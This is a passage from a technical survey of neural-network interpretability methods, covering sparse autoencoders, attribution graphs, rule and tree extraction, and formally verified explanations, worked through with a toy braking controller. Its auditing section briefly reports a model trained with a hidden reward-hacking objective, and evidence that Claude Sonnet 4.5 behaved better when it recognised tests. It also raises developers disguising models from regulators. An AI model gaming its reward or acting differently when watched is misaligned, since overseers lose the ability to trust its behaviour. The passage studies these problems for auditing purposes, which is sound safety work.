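The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. In the example, "animal at strength 1" and "pedestrian at 0.6 plus cyclist at 0.8" both reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) perfectly. The penalty is λ for animal and 1.4λ for pedestrian plus cyclist, so training favours the animal feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 for every hidden value, on one layer of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google.

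The features come without names, so people read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a description, or have a language model do it. Many features seem to have one clear meaning, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. It is harder to establish whether these are the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a correct list of those concepts to check against.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

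Real networks come with no list of their true features, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial hidden values from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on those values. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all from among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and the rare features it misses could be the ones a safety engineer is looking for.

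Researchers compared fully trained autoencoders on real language models with partly random versions. Some of these versions fixed either the feature directions or the patterns that activate the features at random values, while others let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. Good scores on these tests are therefore not enough to show that the features are real, though the trained features may still be meaningful, since even the restricted versions could learn something.

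Features might still be worth having if they helped with practical work. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a language model's hidden values. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then repeated the choice with classifiers built on autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of data, these classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, but average accuracy on fresh data fell slightly. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

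The classifiers also often did worse than simple ones when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One of them had to detect the phrase "living room", but one of the eight features it used was described as responding to scientific equipment. Dropping the features with irrelevant descriptions helped on two of the three tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues examined and hurt on the third. The descriptions therefore have some practical use, but they don't reliably show which features matter.

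Steering is a more direct test of a feature's meaning. If a feature stands for baseball, holding it at a high value should make the model write about baseball. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that simple methods steered models better than autoencoder features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels partly explain this result. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in online forums, then kept the features with a strong effect on the model's output. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a standard method of light retraining, but worse than asking the model to write about the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that asking is a hard comparison for any other method, since developers train models to follow instructions.

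### Tracing a path from input to output

Like the labels for h1 and h2, a list of features and their meanings does not show how they produce a decision. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) adds the connections between features. The researchers train a transcoder instead of an autoencoder. It takes the values entering a block of neurons and uses sparse features to approximate the block's output. These features can then replace the neurons, giving a replacement model with more readable parts.

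For one prompt, they draw a graph of the active features. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the weight connecting them. The links into a feature add up to its total input. Any part of the original computation that the features fail to reproduce enters the graph as an error node, which has no meaning and no links leading into it. A pruning step then removes about nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of roughly 20% of the explained behaviour.

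On (1,1,0,0), the controller's graph has a link of strength 1 from the camera to h1, another from the radar, and a bias of −1. h1 is therefore 1 and adds 2 to the braking score. An engineer can see from the graph that a single sensor would only cancel the bias. Integrated gradients and Shapley values from the all-zero reference could not show this. However, the graph omits the emergency button because h2 is inactive and the method draws only active features.

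The best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. A more direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence for the Texas step because it tests the model itself and not only the replacement model.

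How much of a model such graphs explain depends on how one measures it:

- The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the prompts on which the original was very confident.
- Between pairs of features, the influence that the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier feature off.
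- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The graphs sometimes omit the most interesting step. Language models use attention to move information between words, and the original method does not explain those movements. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because B was marked as the correct option, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

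### Auditing models before release

An auditor may not know what to look for. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a linear classifier on hidden values can show whether a model has a hidden objective but not what the objective is. Labelled features could in principle suggest the objective, since nobody has to name the concept in advance.

Anthropic tested this in March 2025 on a model its researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Of four teams who did not know the objective, three found it. They used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data and conversations with the model, so their success does not show how much the features contributed. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

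Anthropic used internal features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's system card, from September 2025, reports that features related to fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. When the auditors suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested, which the auditors could not have learned by counting its mistakes.

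In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, the auditor is an AI agent. One of its tools reports autoencoder features from 50 fixed prompts. The tool takes the 50 strongest features at each position in the text, then a language model discards features that look merely grammatical and positions where the remaining features do not form a coherent group. Some filtering is unavoidable with so many features, but the agent can miss a warning sign that has a poor label, appears alone or does not come up in those 50 prompts.

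Outside auditors face a further problem because the developer controls the network. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that alters its model so that a regulator's feature visualisations look harmless, and they advise third parties not to rely on such visualisations.

A model's response to unusual input is hard to explain even when the developer cooperates. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing software. The request was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what in the request had triggered the refusal.

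## Logic rules and decision trees that approximate a network

A rule connects the inputs directly to the decision, which a label for a hidden unit does not do. Methods that extract rules or a tree for a whole network either work through the weights unit by unit, or run the network on many inputs and fit rules or a tree to the outputs without using the weights.

### Reading rules off the weights

A program finds rules for a single unit by searching for combinations of inputs that are certain to switch it on. A rule can require a yes/no input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm, which uses the signs of the weights to shorten the search. Turning on an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards switching on, so no rule for "on" needs that input to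 be off. Likewise, no such rule needs an input with a negative weight to be on, which leaves two options per input and 2ⁿ combinations.

KT treats every unit as simply on or off and proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds the combinations of positive inputs that switch the unit on when all the negative inputs are off.
2. For each combination, it finds which negative inputs have to stay off even if the others are on.
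3. It writes the results as rules, then replaces each hidden unit in the output's rules with that unit's own conditions.

Fu designed KT for units whose values run smoothly from 0 to 1, but it also works on the controller if a hidden unit counts as on whenever its value is positive. For h1, the camera alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is not enough, and neither is the radar alone. Together they give 1. For h2, the button alone gives 1, but maintenance mode would bring the total back to 0, so it has to be off. Either hidden unit alone raises the score to 2 − 1 = 1. Substituting the conditions for h1 and h2 gives

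brake if x1 and x2, or if x3 and not x4

This is the complete rule from the earlier count, and it settles all sixteen inputs correctly.

It is exact only because yes/no inputs always set the hidden units to 0 or 1. If the camera and the radar each reported an obstacle with 0.7 confidence, h1 would be 0.4. KT would count h1 as on and predict braking, but the score would be 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the vehicle would not brake.

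The search also remains exponential. Four inputs have 16 combinations, but a unit with 228 inputs has 2^228, a number with 69 digits. Programs therefore limit the number of conditions in a rule, which means they can miss some rules. The resulting list can still be long. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and extracted more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs of a medical network.

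### Rules that count conditions

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists of rules often repeat a single pattern. If a unit is on whenever any three of four conditions hold, an ordinary rule set needs four rules, one for each trio. A single rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold" replaces all four. The reduction grows quickly with more conditions, and "at least 10 of these 20" replaces 184,756 ordinary rules.

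Their algorithm looks for these rules by grouping inputs with similar weights and giving every input in a group the group's average weight. They illustrate it with a unit that has four weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. Suppose the unit switches on when the total exceeds 11. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs reach 12.2 by themselves. The light inputs never make a difference, so the rule is that the unit switches on if at least two of the three heavy inputs are on. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs to each unit.

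The algorithm also deletes any group that makes no difference to the unit on any training example. This step is riskier, because if nobody had pressed the emergency button in the controller's training data, the algorithm would remove the button from the rules.

Towell and Shavlik tested the M-of-N method on two DNA tasks, using networks that started from biologists' rules and then learned from examples. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, where cells cut out superfluous DNA. A search similar to KT produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method produced nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links.

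On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks. But five of the nine promoter rules are still weighted sums. One is true if 3.0 times the number of matches with one DNA pattern, plus 1.8 times the number with another, is more than 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", and a reader has to do arithmetic to use them.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

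Trepan, a program from the mid-1990s described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree using the network as an oracle, which means it can run the network on any input to get a label. An ordinary tree learner has few examples left when it chooses the lower tests, because every test splits the training examples into smaller groups. Trepan can generate more inputs that pass all the tests higher up and label them with the network, so it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each test. However, it draws the value of each feature separately, so some of the generated inputs may be combinations that never occur in practice.

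The program next expands the part of the tree with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a given point in the tree. Fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree gives the same output as the network.

If the first test for the controller is whether both sensors see an obstacle, four of the sixteen inputs take the "yes" branch. The controller brakes on all four, so that branch scores 4/16 × 0 = 0. The other twelve take the "no" branch, where the tree predicts no braking and is wrong on three. That branch scores 12/16 × 3/12 = 3/16, so Trepan expands it next. A second test, whether the button is pressed and maintenance mode is off, makes the tree exact. Both are M-of-N tests, which Trepan allows. The smallest exact tree that tests one input at a time would need six tests.

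Craven and Shavlik tried Trepan on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 units and limited each tree to 15 tests. The table shows the results on examples not used to train the network or build the tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average tests in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
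| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees were more accurate than trees that a standard program learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree also used only 10 tests, compared with 155 in the standard program's tree. The trees are less impressive as explanations of the networks, because the promoter tree gives a different answer from its network on one sequence in seven. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that some tasks may need very large trees for high fidelity.

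### High fidelity and a missing emergency button

High fidelity can hide a serious error if the inputs that matter most are rare. An engineer might compare a tree with the controller on 10,000 moments from the vehicle's log. In 9,400 of them, neither sensor detects an obstacle and nobody presses the emergency button. In 590, both sensors detect an obstacle. In the remaining 10, neither sensor detects an obstacle, but someone presses the button with maintenance mode off.

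A tree that predicts braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle matches the controller on 9,990 of these moments, a fidelity of 99.9%. On the ten emergencies, its fidelity is zero. If each of the sixteen possible inputs counts once, its fidelity is 13/16, or 81%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs were used to measure it.

Trepan would probably stop at this tree. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, it stops adding tests to a branch once it calculates that at least 95% of the inputs there very likely lead to the same output. In the "no" branch, the controller stays off the brakes 99.9% of the time, so Trepan would never test the button.

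Towell and Shavlik found a similar pattern in real networks. On splice junctions, their M-of-N rules matched the network's answer on 95% of the training examples that the network got right, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. On promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%. The networks seldom made mistakes on their training examples, so the lower figures are based on few cases.

The promoter task has only two answers, so whenever the rules disagreed with a mistaken network, the rules were right. This makes them useful for finding promoters, and Towell and Shavlik suggest that leaving out the weak links removed some of what the network had learned from accidents of the training data. But those links also affect the network's decisions, and their effects add up. Anyone investigating a wrong decision needs rules that make the same mistake as the network.

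### One tree for a deep network

Zhang and colleagues concede that a single decision tree is unlikely to approximate a deep network faithfully. Most of the global methods they review date from the early years of neural networks, and researchers usually tested them only on small datasets such as Iris, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. The concession is awkward for a survey that ranks rules first, because it means that global rule sets are hardest to obtain for the networks that most need explaining.

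Any ReLU network can be written exactly as a decision tree, because once we know which hidden units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. The controller has two hidden units, so its tree has at most four cases. When only h1 is on, the score is 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1, which also gives the right answer when both sensors are at 0.7. But a network with 600 hidden units has up to 2^600 cases, a 181-digit number, although many of them may be impossible. The tests in such a tree are also weighted sums of many inputs, which people can't read as ordinary conditions.

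*Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) builds trees of this kind path by path. It traces an input's activations through each layer, turns them into a path, and merges the paths for different inputs into one tree. This lets a reader examine one decision without writing out the whole tree. However, a path made of activation values is closer to a record of the calculation than to a reason for the decision. The prototype also accepts convolutional networks.

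Rules about images can be hard to understand because of what their conditions describe, as well as how many conditions they have. A rule about the brightness of pixel 312, for example, doesn't explain a classification. *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024) instead uses rules about the parts of an image and how they are arranged. One such rule might be that a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth. To learn these rules, the method first locates the parts, either with an attribution method or by finding learned concepts in a hidden layer. It then lists the parts and their spatial relations for images the network accepts and rejects, and a program searches for a rule that separates the two groups.

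In Rabold's example, a fracture in the middle of the thighbone may need only a cast, but one in the neck of the bone can require an expensive prosthesis. A heat map can highlight both the fracture and the bone without showing that the answer depended on their relative position.

*Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (Ferreira dos Santos, 2025) applies a similar idea to large image networks such as ResNet-152. It takes concepts from Network Dissection, which labels hidden units by their overlap with marked objects. It takes relations from a database of common-sense knowledge and checks them against annotated photographs before learning rules. This makes the rules easier to read, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the rules. A relation can also be true of the world and of the photograph without the network having used it.

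### Rules for a single decision

Zhang and colleagues observe that newer rule methods have mostly given up on the whole network and explain single decisions or groups of similar inputs. One such explanation is an anchor, which Ribeiro and colleagues developed from LIME. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost always leads to the same output as the decision being explained. Two numbers describe it:

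precision = share of the inputs meeting the conditions that get the same output

coverage = share of all inputs that meet the conditions

The program looks for conditions with precision above a chosen level, such as 95%, and picks those with the widest coverage. These are some candidate conditions for explaining why the controller brakes on (1,1,0,0), assuming all sixteen inputs are equally likely.

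| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sees an obstacle | 62.5% | 50% |
| Camera sees an obstacle, maintenance mode off | 75% | 25% |
| Camera and radar see an obstacle | 100% | 25% |
| Camera and radar see an obstacle, maintenance mode off | 100% | 12.5% |

The third row is the anchor. It tells the reader where it applies, which LIME's weights do not.

But precision, like fidelity, depends on the choice of inputs. On a real road the two sensors would nearly always agree. If the radar confirmed 97% of the camera's detections, the rule "the camera sees an obstacle" would have at least 97% precision and wider coverage than the correct rule. The program would then choose it, giving the same false explanation as the invented text generator did earlier. Even a rule with 100% precision on a large sample could have exceptions, and ruling them out takes a proof.

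A contrastive explanation describes which features had to be present and which had to be absent. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the smallest set of present features that produces the output on its own, and the smallest set of absent features that would change the output if added. When the controller brakes on (0,0,1,0), the explanation is that someone has pressed the button and maintenance mode is off. On (1,1,0,0), the camera and the radar have to be present, and no absence matters.

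These statements distinguish two controllers that integrated gradients could not. On the input (1,1,0,0), the smallest sufficient set contains both detections for the controller that needs both sensors, but only one for the controller that brakes on either.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "if the radar had detected nothing, the vehicle would not have braked", establishes the network's output for only two inputs, no more than an example or a set of attribution scores does. Zhang and colleagues review a method that searches for the smallest edit to an image that changes its predicted class. A small edit can produce an unrealistic image, so another method requires the edited input to follow the patterns in the data.

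### Training a network to follow rules

If a trained network is too complicated for a small tree, its developers can make simplicity part of the training. Tree regularisation, the method of Mike Wu and colleagues, does this by minimising

total loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

During training, the method fits a decision tree to the network's current outputs and measures the tree's average path length, which is the average number of tests an input goes through before reaching an answer. The path length does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can't reduce it directly. A second, smaller network therefore learns to predict the path length from those weights, and training reduces this prediction instead.

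The penalty can change what the network does. An exact tree for the controller, with one input per test, has an average path length of 2.625 over the sixteen inputs. A controller that ignored the button would need 1.5 tests on average but would make the wrong decision on 3 of the 16 inputs, an error of 0.1875. The simpler controller has the lower total loss once λ is above 1/6. Its tree would describe it exactly, but the emergency button would not work. A later version of the method penalises a separate tree for each region of the inputs, so that one small tree doesn't have to cover all of them.

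*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a global explanation usually can't match the predictive power of a deep model. Its method, SELOR, makes the network select a separate rule for each input, such as "if 'awesome' appears at least twice, the review is positive" for a film review. The prediction can depend only on this rule, so the rule can't be a false justification for a prediction based on other information.

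The confidence in a rule comes from the training data:

confidence = (matching examples with that label + β) / (matching examples + K × β)

K is the number of possible labels, and β is a learned number that makes the method more cautious about rare rules. With two labels and β = 1, a rule that is right on 9 of 10 matching examples has a confidence of 0.83, while one that is right on 900 of 1,000 has 0.90. A second network estimates these values because there are too many possible rules to check each one. The user can see exactly how the rule leads to the prediction, but the reason the network chose that rule is hidden in its weights.

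### Letting the rules take over

Fidelity stops being a problem if the rules make the decision themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe one method in which a rule set replaces the network on part of the inputs and the network handles the rest. Accuracy drops slightly or not at all, depending on the share of inputs the rules handle.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that fits a decision tree to the choices of a control network, which chooses an action in every situation. The tree then replaces the network entirely, because existing software can prove properties of a tree much more easily than of a large network.

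VIPER also deals with rare but important inputs. Training the network produces an estimate of the future reward for each action, called its Q-value, and VIPER gives more weight to situations where the worst action has a much lower Q-value than the best. In the log of 10,000 moments, suppose this difference is 1,000 times as large in an emergency as at any other time. The ten emergencies would then have slightly more than half of the total weight, so a tree that ignored the button would do very badly. This works only if the Q-values reflect how dangerous a mistake is.

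Bastani and colleagues produced three trees and proved that one is robust when playing a variant of the video game Pong, another never loses a simplified version of the game, and the third keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it came from. In all three tasks, the input is a short list of quantities, such as the position and speed of the ball, so the trees did not have to interpret camera images.

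In the simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes replaced a network with 600 neurons. The ball's movement and the tree's decisions both follow linear formulas within each region of the game, so Bastani and colleagues could express whether the ball ever gets past the paddle as a set of logical conditions. Z3, a program that checks whether such conditions can all hold at once, took less than five seconds. It found that the tree could fail when the ball started on the right. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

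## Logic rules proved to hold for a network

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of a tree that had replaced the network. Other methods prove that a rule holds for the network itself, so the rule can't have hidden exceptions, as an anchor can.

### Sets of features that force a decision

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values, held fixed, force the network's decision. Let f be the network, v the input whose decision needs explaining, and X the set of features. X forces the decision if

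for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

It is minimal if removing any feature from X makes this false. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) treats such a set as a rule because the set gives one condition per feature and a result.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features that could change the decision while all the others stay as they are:

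for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

This is narrower than the explanations of Dhurandhar and colleagues, which also list features that are enough to produce the output.

For the input (1,1,0,0), the controller has one abductive explanation, {x1, x2}, and two contrastive ones, {x1} and {x2}. If someone also presses the button, the input becomes (1,1,1,0), which adds a second abductive explanation, {x3, x4}, because a pressed button with maintenance mode off also forces braking. Preventing braking then requires changing one variable in each pair, so there are four contrastive explanations.

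Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, describes abductive explanations as exactly the minimal sets of features that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. If a set shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, all of that explanation's features would be free to change, and changing them could change the decision.

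Both kinds are closely related to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a network's answer. A program can show that X forces the decision by proving that no adversarial example exists with the features in X held fixed, though the proof covers only the range of changes the program considered. If such an example does exist, X does not force the decision. Tools built to test networks for robustness can therefore also compute explanations.

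### Freeing one feature at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with every feature fixed. It frees one feature and uses a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. A verifier is a program that searches for an input with a different output or a proof that there is none. If the decision can change, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free. It then repeats the check for the next feature.

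On (1,1,0,0), the controller needs four checks:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, camera | x2, x3, x4 | Yes, on (0,1,0,0) | Fix it again |
| x2, radar | x1, x3, x4 | Yes, on (1,0,0,0) | Fix it again |
| x3, button | x1, x2, x4 | No | Leave it free |
| x4, maintenance mode | x1, x2 | No | Leave it free |

The resulting rule, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 force braking", guarantees braking on 4 of the 16 inputs. It has the same conditions as the anchor, but it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. When the radar confirms 97% of the camera's detections, the anchor program chooses the camera alone. The deletion algorithm still keeps the radar, because a single input on which the camera sees an obstacle and the vehicle does not brake disproves a rule based on the camera alone.

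For the controller that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the algorithm first frees the camera, which doesn't change the decision. It must then keep the radar fixed, because freeing both would allow (0,0,0,0), where the controller does not brake. The resulting rule, "x2 = 1 forces braking", determines the decision for eight inputs. If the algorithm had started with the radar, it would have kept the camera fixed instead.

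The order in which an algorithm frees inputs can also affect the length of the rule. Suppose the either-sensor controller receives (1,1,1,0). An algorithm that frees the sensors first keeps two conditions, the pressed button and maintenance mode being off, although one sensor would have been enough. The rule is minimal because neither condition can be dropped, but it is not the shortest possible.

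The algorithm can be useful even for a decision tree. One of the smallest exact trees for the controller tests the camera first. On (1,0,0,0), its path is "the camera detects an obstacle, the radar does not, nobody has pressed the button, so do not brake". The radar and button conditions are enough to force this decision, so the camera condition is redundant. Marques-Silva reports that tree paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions, and uses this to dispute the common claim that a decision tree needs no further explanation.

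### Why the proofs take so long

The algorithm needs only one check per feature, but each check must cover every combination of values of the free features. A verifier can avoid listing these combinations by analyzing which hidden units are on, but the number of on/off patterns also grows exponentially. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

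Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise results from 2020 by Barceló and colleagues:

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that forces the decision | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest set that can change the decision | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that contains NP and is probably larger. The first task belongs to this class because the program searches for a small set of features and, for each candidate set, searches the values of the remaining features to check that none of them change the decision.

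These results describe the worst case, and Marques-Silva points out that solvers often do much better in practice. For example, they can efficiently explain random forests (models that combine many decision trees), although that problem is also hard in theory. But the approach, which researchers first tried in 2019, still does not work on medium and large neural networks.

### Merging hidden units

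In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by running them on a smaller network. They merge hidden units that behave similarly and keep track of the largest error this could cause. The smaller network therefore gives a range for each class's score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least the highest possible score for every other class, the decision also holds in the original network.

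If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample works there, the feature has to stay fixed. If it fails, the merging was too coarse, so the program splits some of the merged units and checks again. It starts with 10% of the original number of units and adds 10 percentage points at a time, up to the full network if necessary.

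The digit classifier in the tests had seven layers of 200 hidden units. The classifiers for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs had two convolutional layers, followed by ordinary layers of at most 128 units. The table gives the average time for a complete explanation. It also gives the average explanation size under a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Pixels | Time, standard | Time, merged | Size at limit, standard | Size at limit, merged |
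|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The method saves a lot of time, but explaining a traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The anchor method took about a second or less per image, but its explanations guaranteed the network's decision for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

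Bassan and colleagues also tested a network from an aircraft-taxiing benchmark that uses pictures from a camera on the wing. The network outputs a number, so an explanation must keep that number within a set tolerance. Their method took 36 seconds, compared with the 8,815 seconds an earlier paper reported for the same architecture. The explanations averaged 699 features.

### Freeing many features at once

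Checking features one at a time is slow, but a program can't free all the features that pass an individual check. In the either-sensor controller on (1,1,0,0), freeing only the camera or only the radar is harmless, but freeing both can stop the vehicle from braking.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this by adding up the damage that a batch of features could do. For a set A of features to free, they compute

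Φ(A) = maxᵢ ( bᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ )

The maximum is over the competing classes i, and the sum is over the features j in A. The number bᵢ is an upper bound on class i's lead over the predicted class when nothing changes, so it is negative if class i is certainly behind. The number cᵢⱼ is the most that changing feature j could add to that bound. If Φ(A) is 0 or less, no competing class can score higher than the predicted class, and the program can free the whole batch.

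Suppose there is one competing class, with b = −10, and three features that could add 3, 4 and 5. The first two bring the total to −3, so the program can free them together. Adding the third brings it to 2, so that feature has to stay fixed for now. The bounds get looser as more features vary, so FAME first allows only a limited number to vary at once, frees what it can, then recalculates the bounds and tries again.

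These bounds are fast to compute but conservative, so FAME may keep features that it could have freed. An exact verifier can free these features at the end. The table compares this combination with VERIX+, the best earlier method, which uses the exact verifier throughout.

| Network | Features, VERIX+ | Time, VERIX+ | Features, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 224 | 13.7 s |
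| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 114 | 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, but its explanations were slightly larger on one. The networks are tiny; the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each.

The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues explained is ResNet-2B, trained on CIFAR-10. It is in the same family as the ResNet with 50 million parameters but has only five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated batches freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. That leaves about 548 pixels in the explanation, more than half the image. For the full procedure, which adds a final check of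 single pixels, Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 freed pixels and do not explain why the number is lower. Both explanations guarantee the network's decision, but nobody has proved that either is minimal.

### What the guarantee covers

The image results above guarantee the decision only if each free pixel changes by no more than a set amount, called the radius. For ResNet-2B, the radius was 2 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues used 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

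The radius can change the explanation. Suppose the controller's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and the original input is still (1,1,0,0). With a radius below 0.25, the vehicle brakes however the inputs change, so the explanation is empty. From 0.25 up to 0.5, fixing one sensor is enough to guarantee braking. From 0.5 upwards, the explanation contains both sensors. A reader who saw the explanation for a radius of 0.3 could easily but wrongly conclude that one detection is enough to make the vehicle brake.

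Bassan and colleagues' digit explanations grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. They note that in one traffic-sign picture the red ring around the sign "does not seem to be very important", because their program could let those pixels vary. But the proof shows only that slight changes in the ring's colour don't matter, not what the network would do if the ring were missing.

A rule with 224 conditions, each giving the exact brightness of one pixel, is also a logic rule only in form. The program highlights the pixels on the picture, and the viewer has to guess what they have in common, as with a saliency map. The pixels may at least be in the right place, since 93% of those highlighted in Bassan and colleagues' traffic-sign explanations lay within the marked sign, compared with 60% for anchors.

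A rule would be more useful if its conditions were ranges instead of exact values. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which let each fixed feature take any value in a set. If the controller's sensors report confidence from 0 to 1, the condition "both sensors are above 0.75" forces braking and covers far more situations than "both sensors are at exactly 1".

Ignoring inputs that never occur can also shorten rules. If the camera and the radar always agree, either one alone is enough to force braking in every situation that occurs. Marques-Silva describes a method that infers and uses such constraints on the inputs. This could be dangerous for a brake, because the guarantee would no longer cover a broken sensor.

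A third option is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. The rule then has to satisfy

P( f(z) = f(v), given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. This gives up an important property. Under the strict definition, fixing another feature never weakens the guarantee. Under this one it can. With all sixteen inputs equally likely, the controller brakes with probability 7/16, or 44%, when nothing is fixed. Fixing the button at its actual value, unpressed, lowers this to 25%. Deleting features one at a time therefore no longer guarantees a minimal set, and according to Bassan, Huang and Katz, finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

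The problem becomes easier for explanations of a whole network. The program then measures how often two inputs that agree on the features in X also get the same output. For the controller, two random inputs get the same output 51% of the time, and two that agree on both sensors do so 72% of the time. This rate never falls when X grows, so deletion works again, and it takes only polynomial time for a neural network if the rate is computed over a fixed dataset. However, the result lists only the features, not the values that lead to each output.

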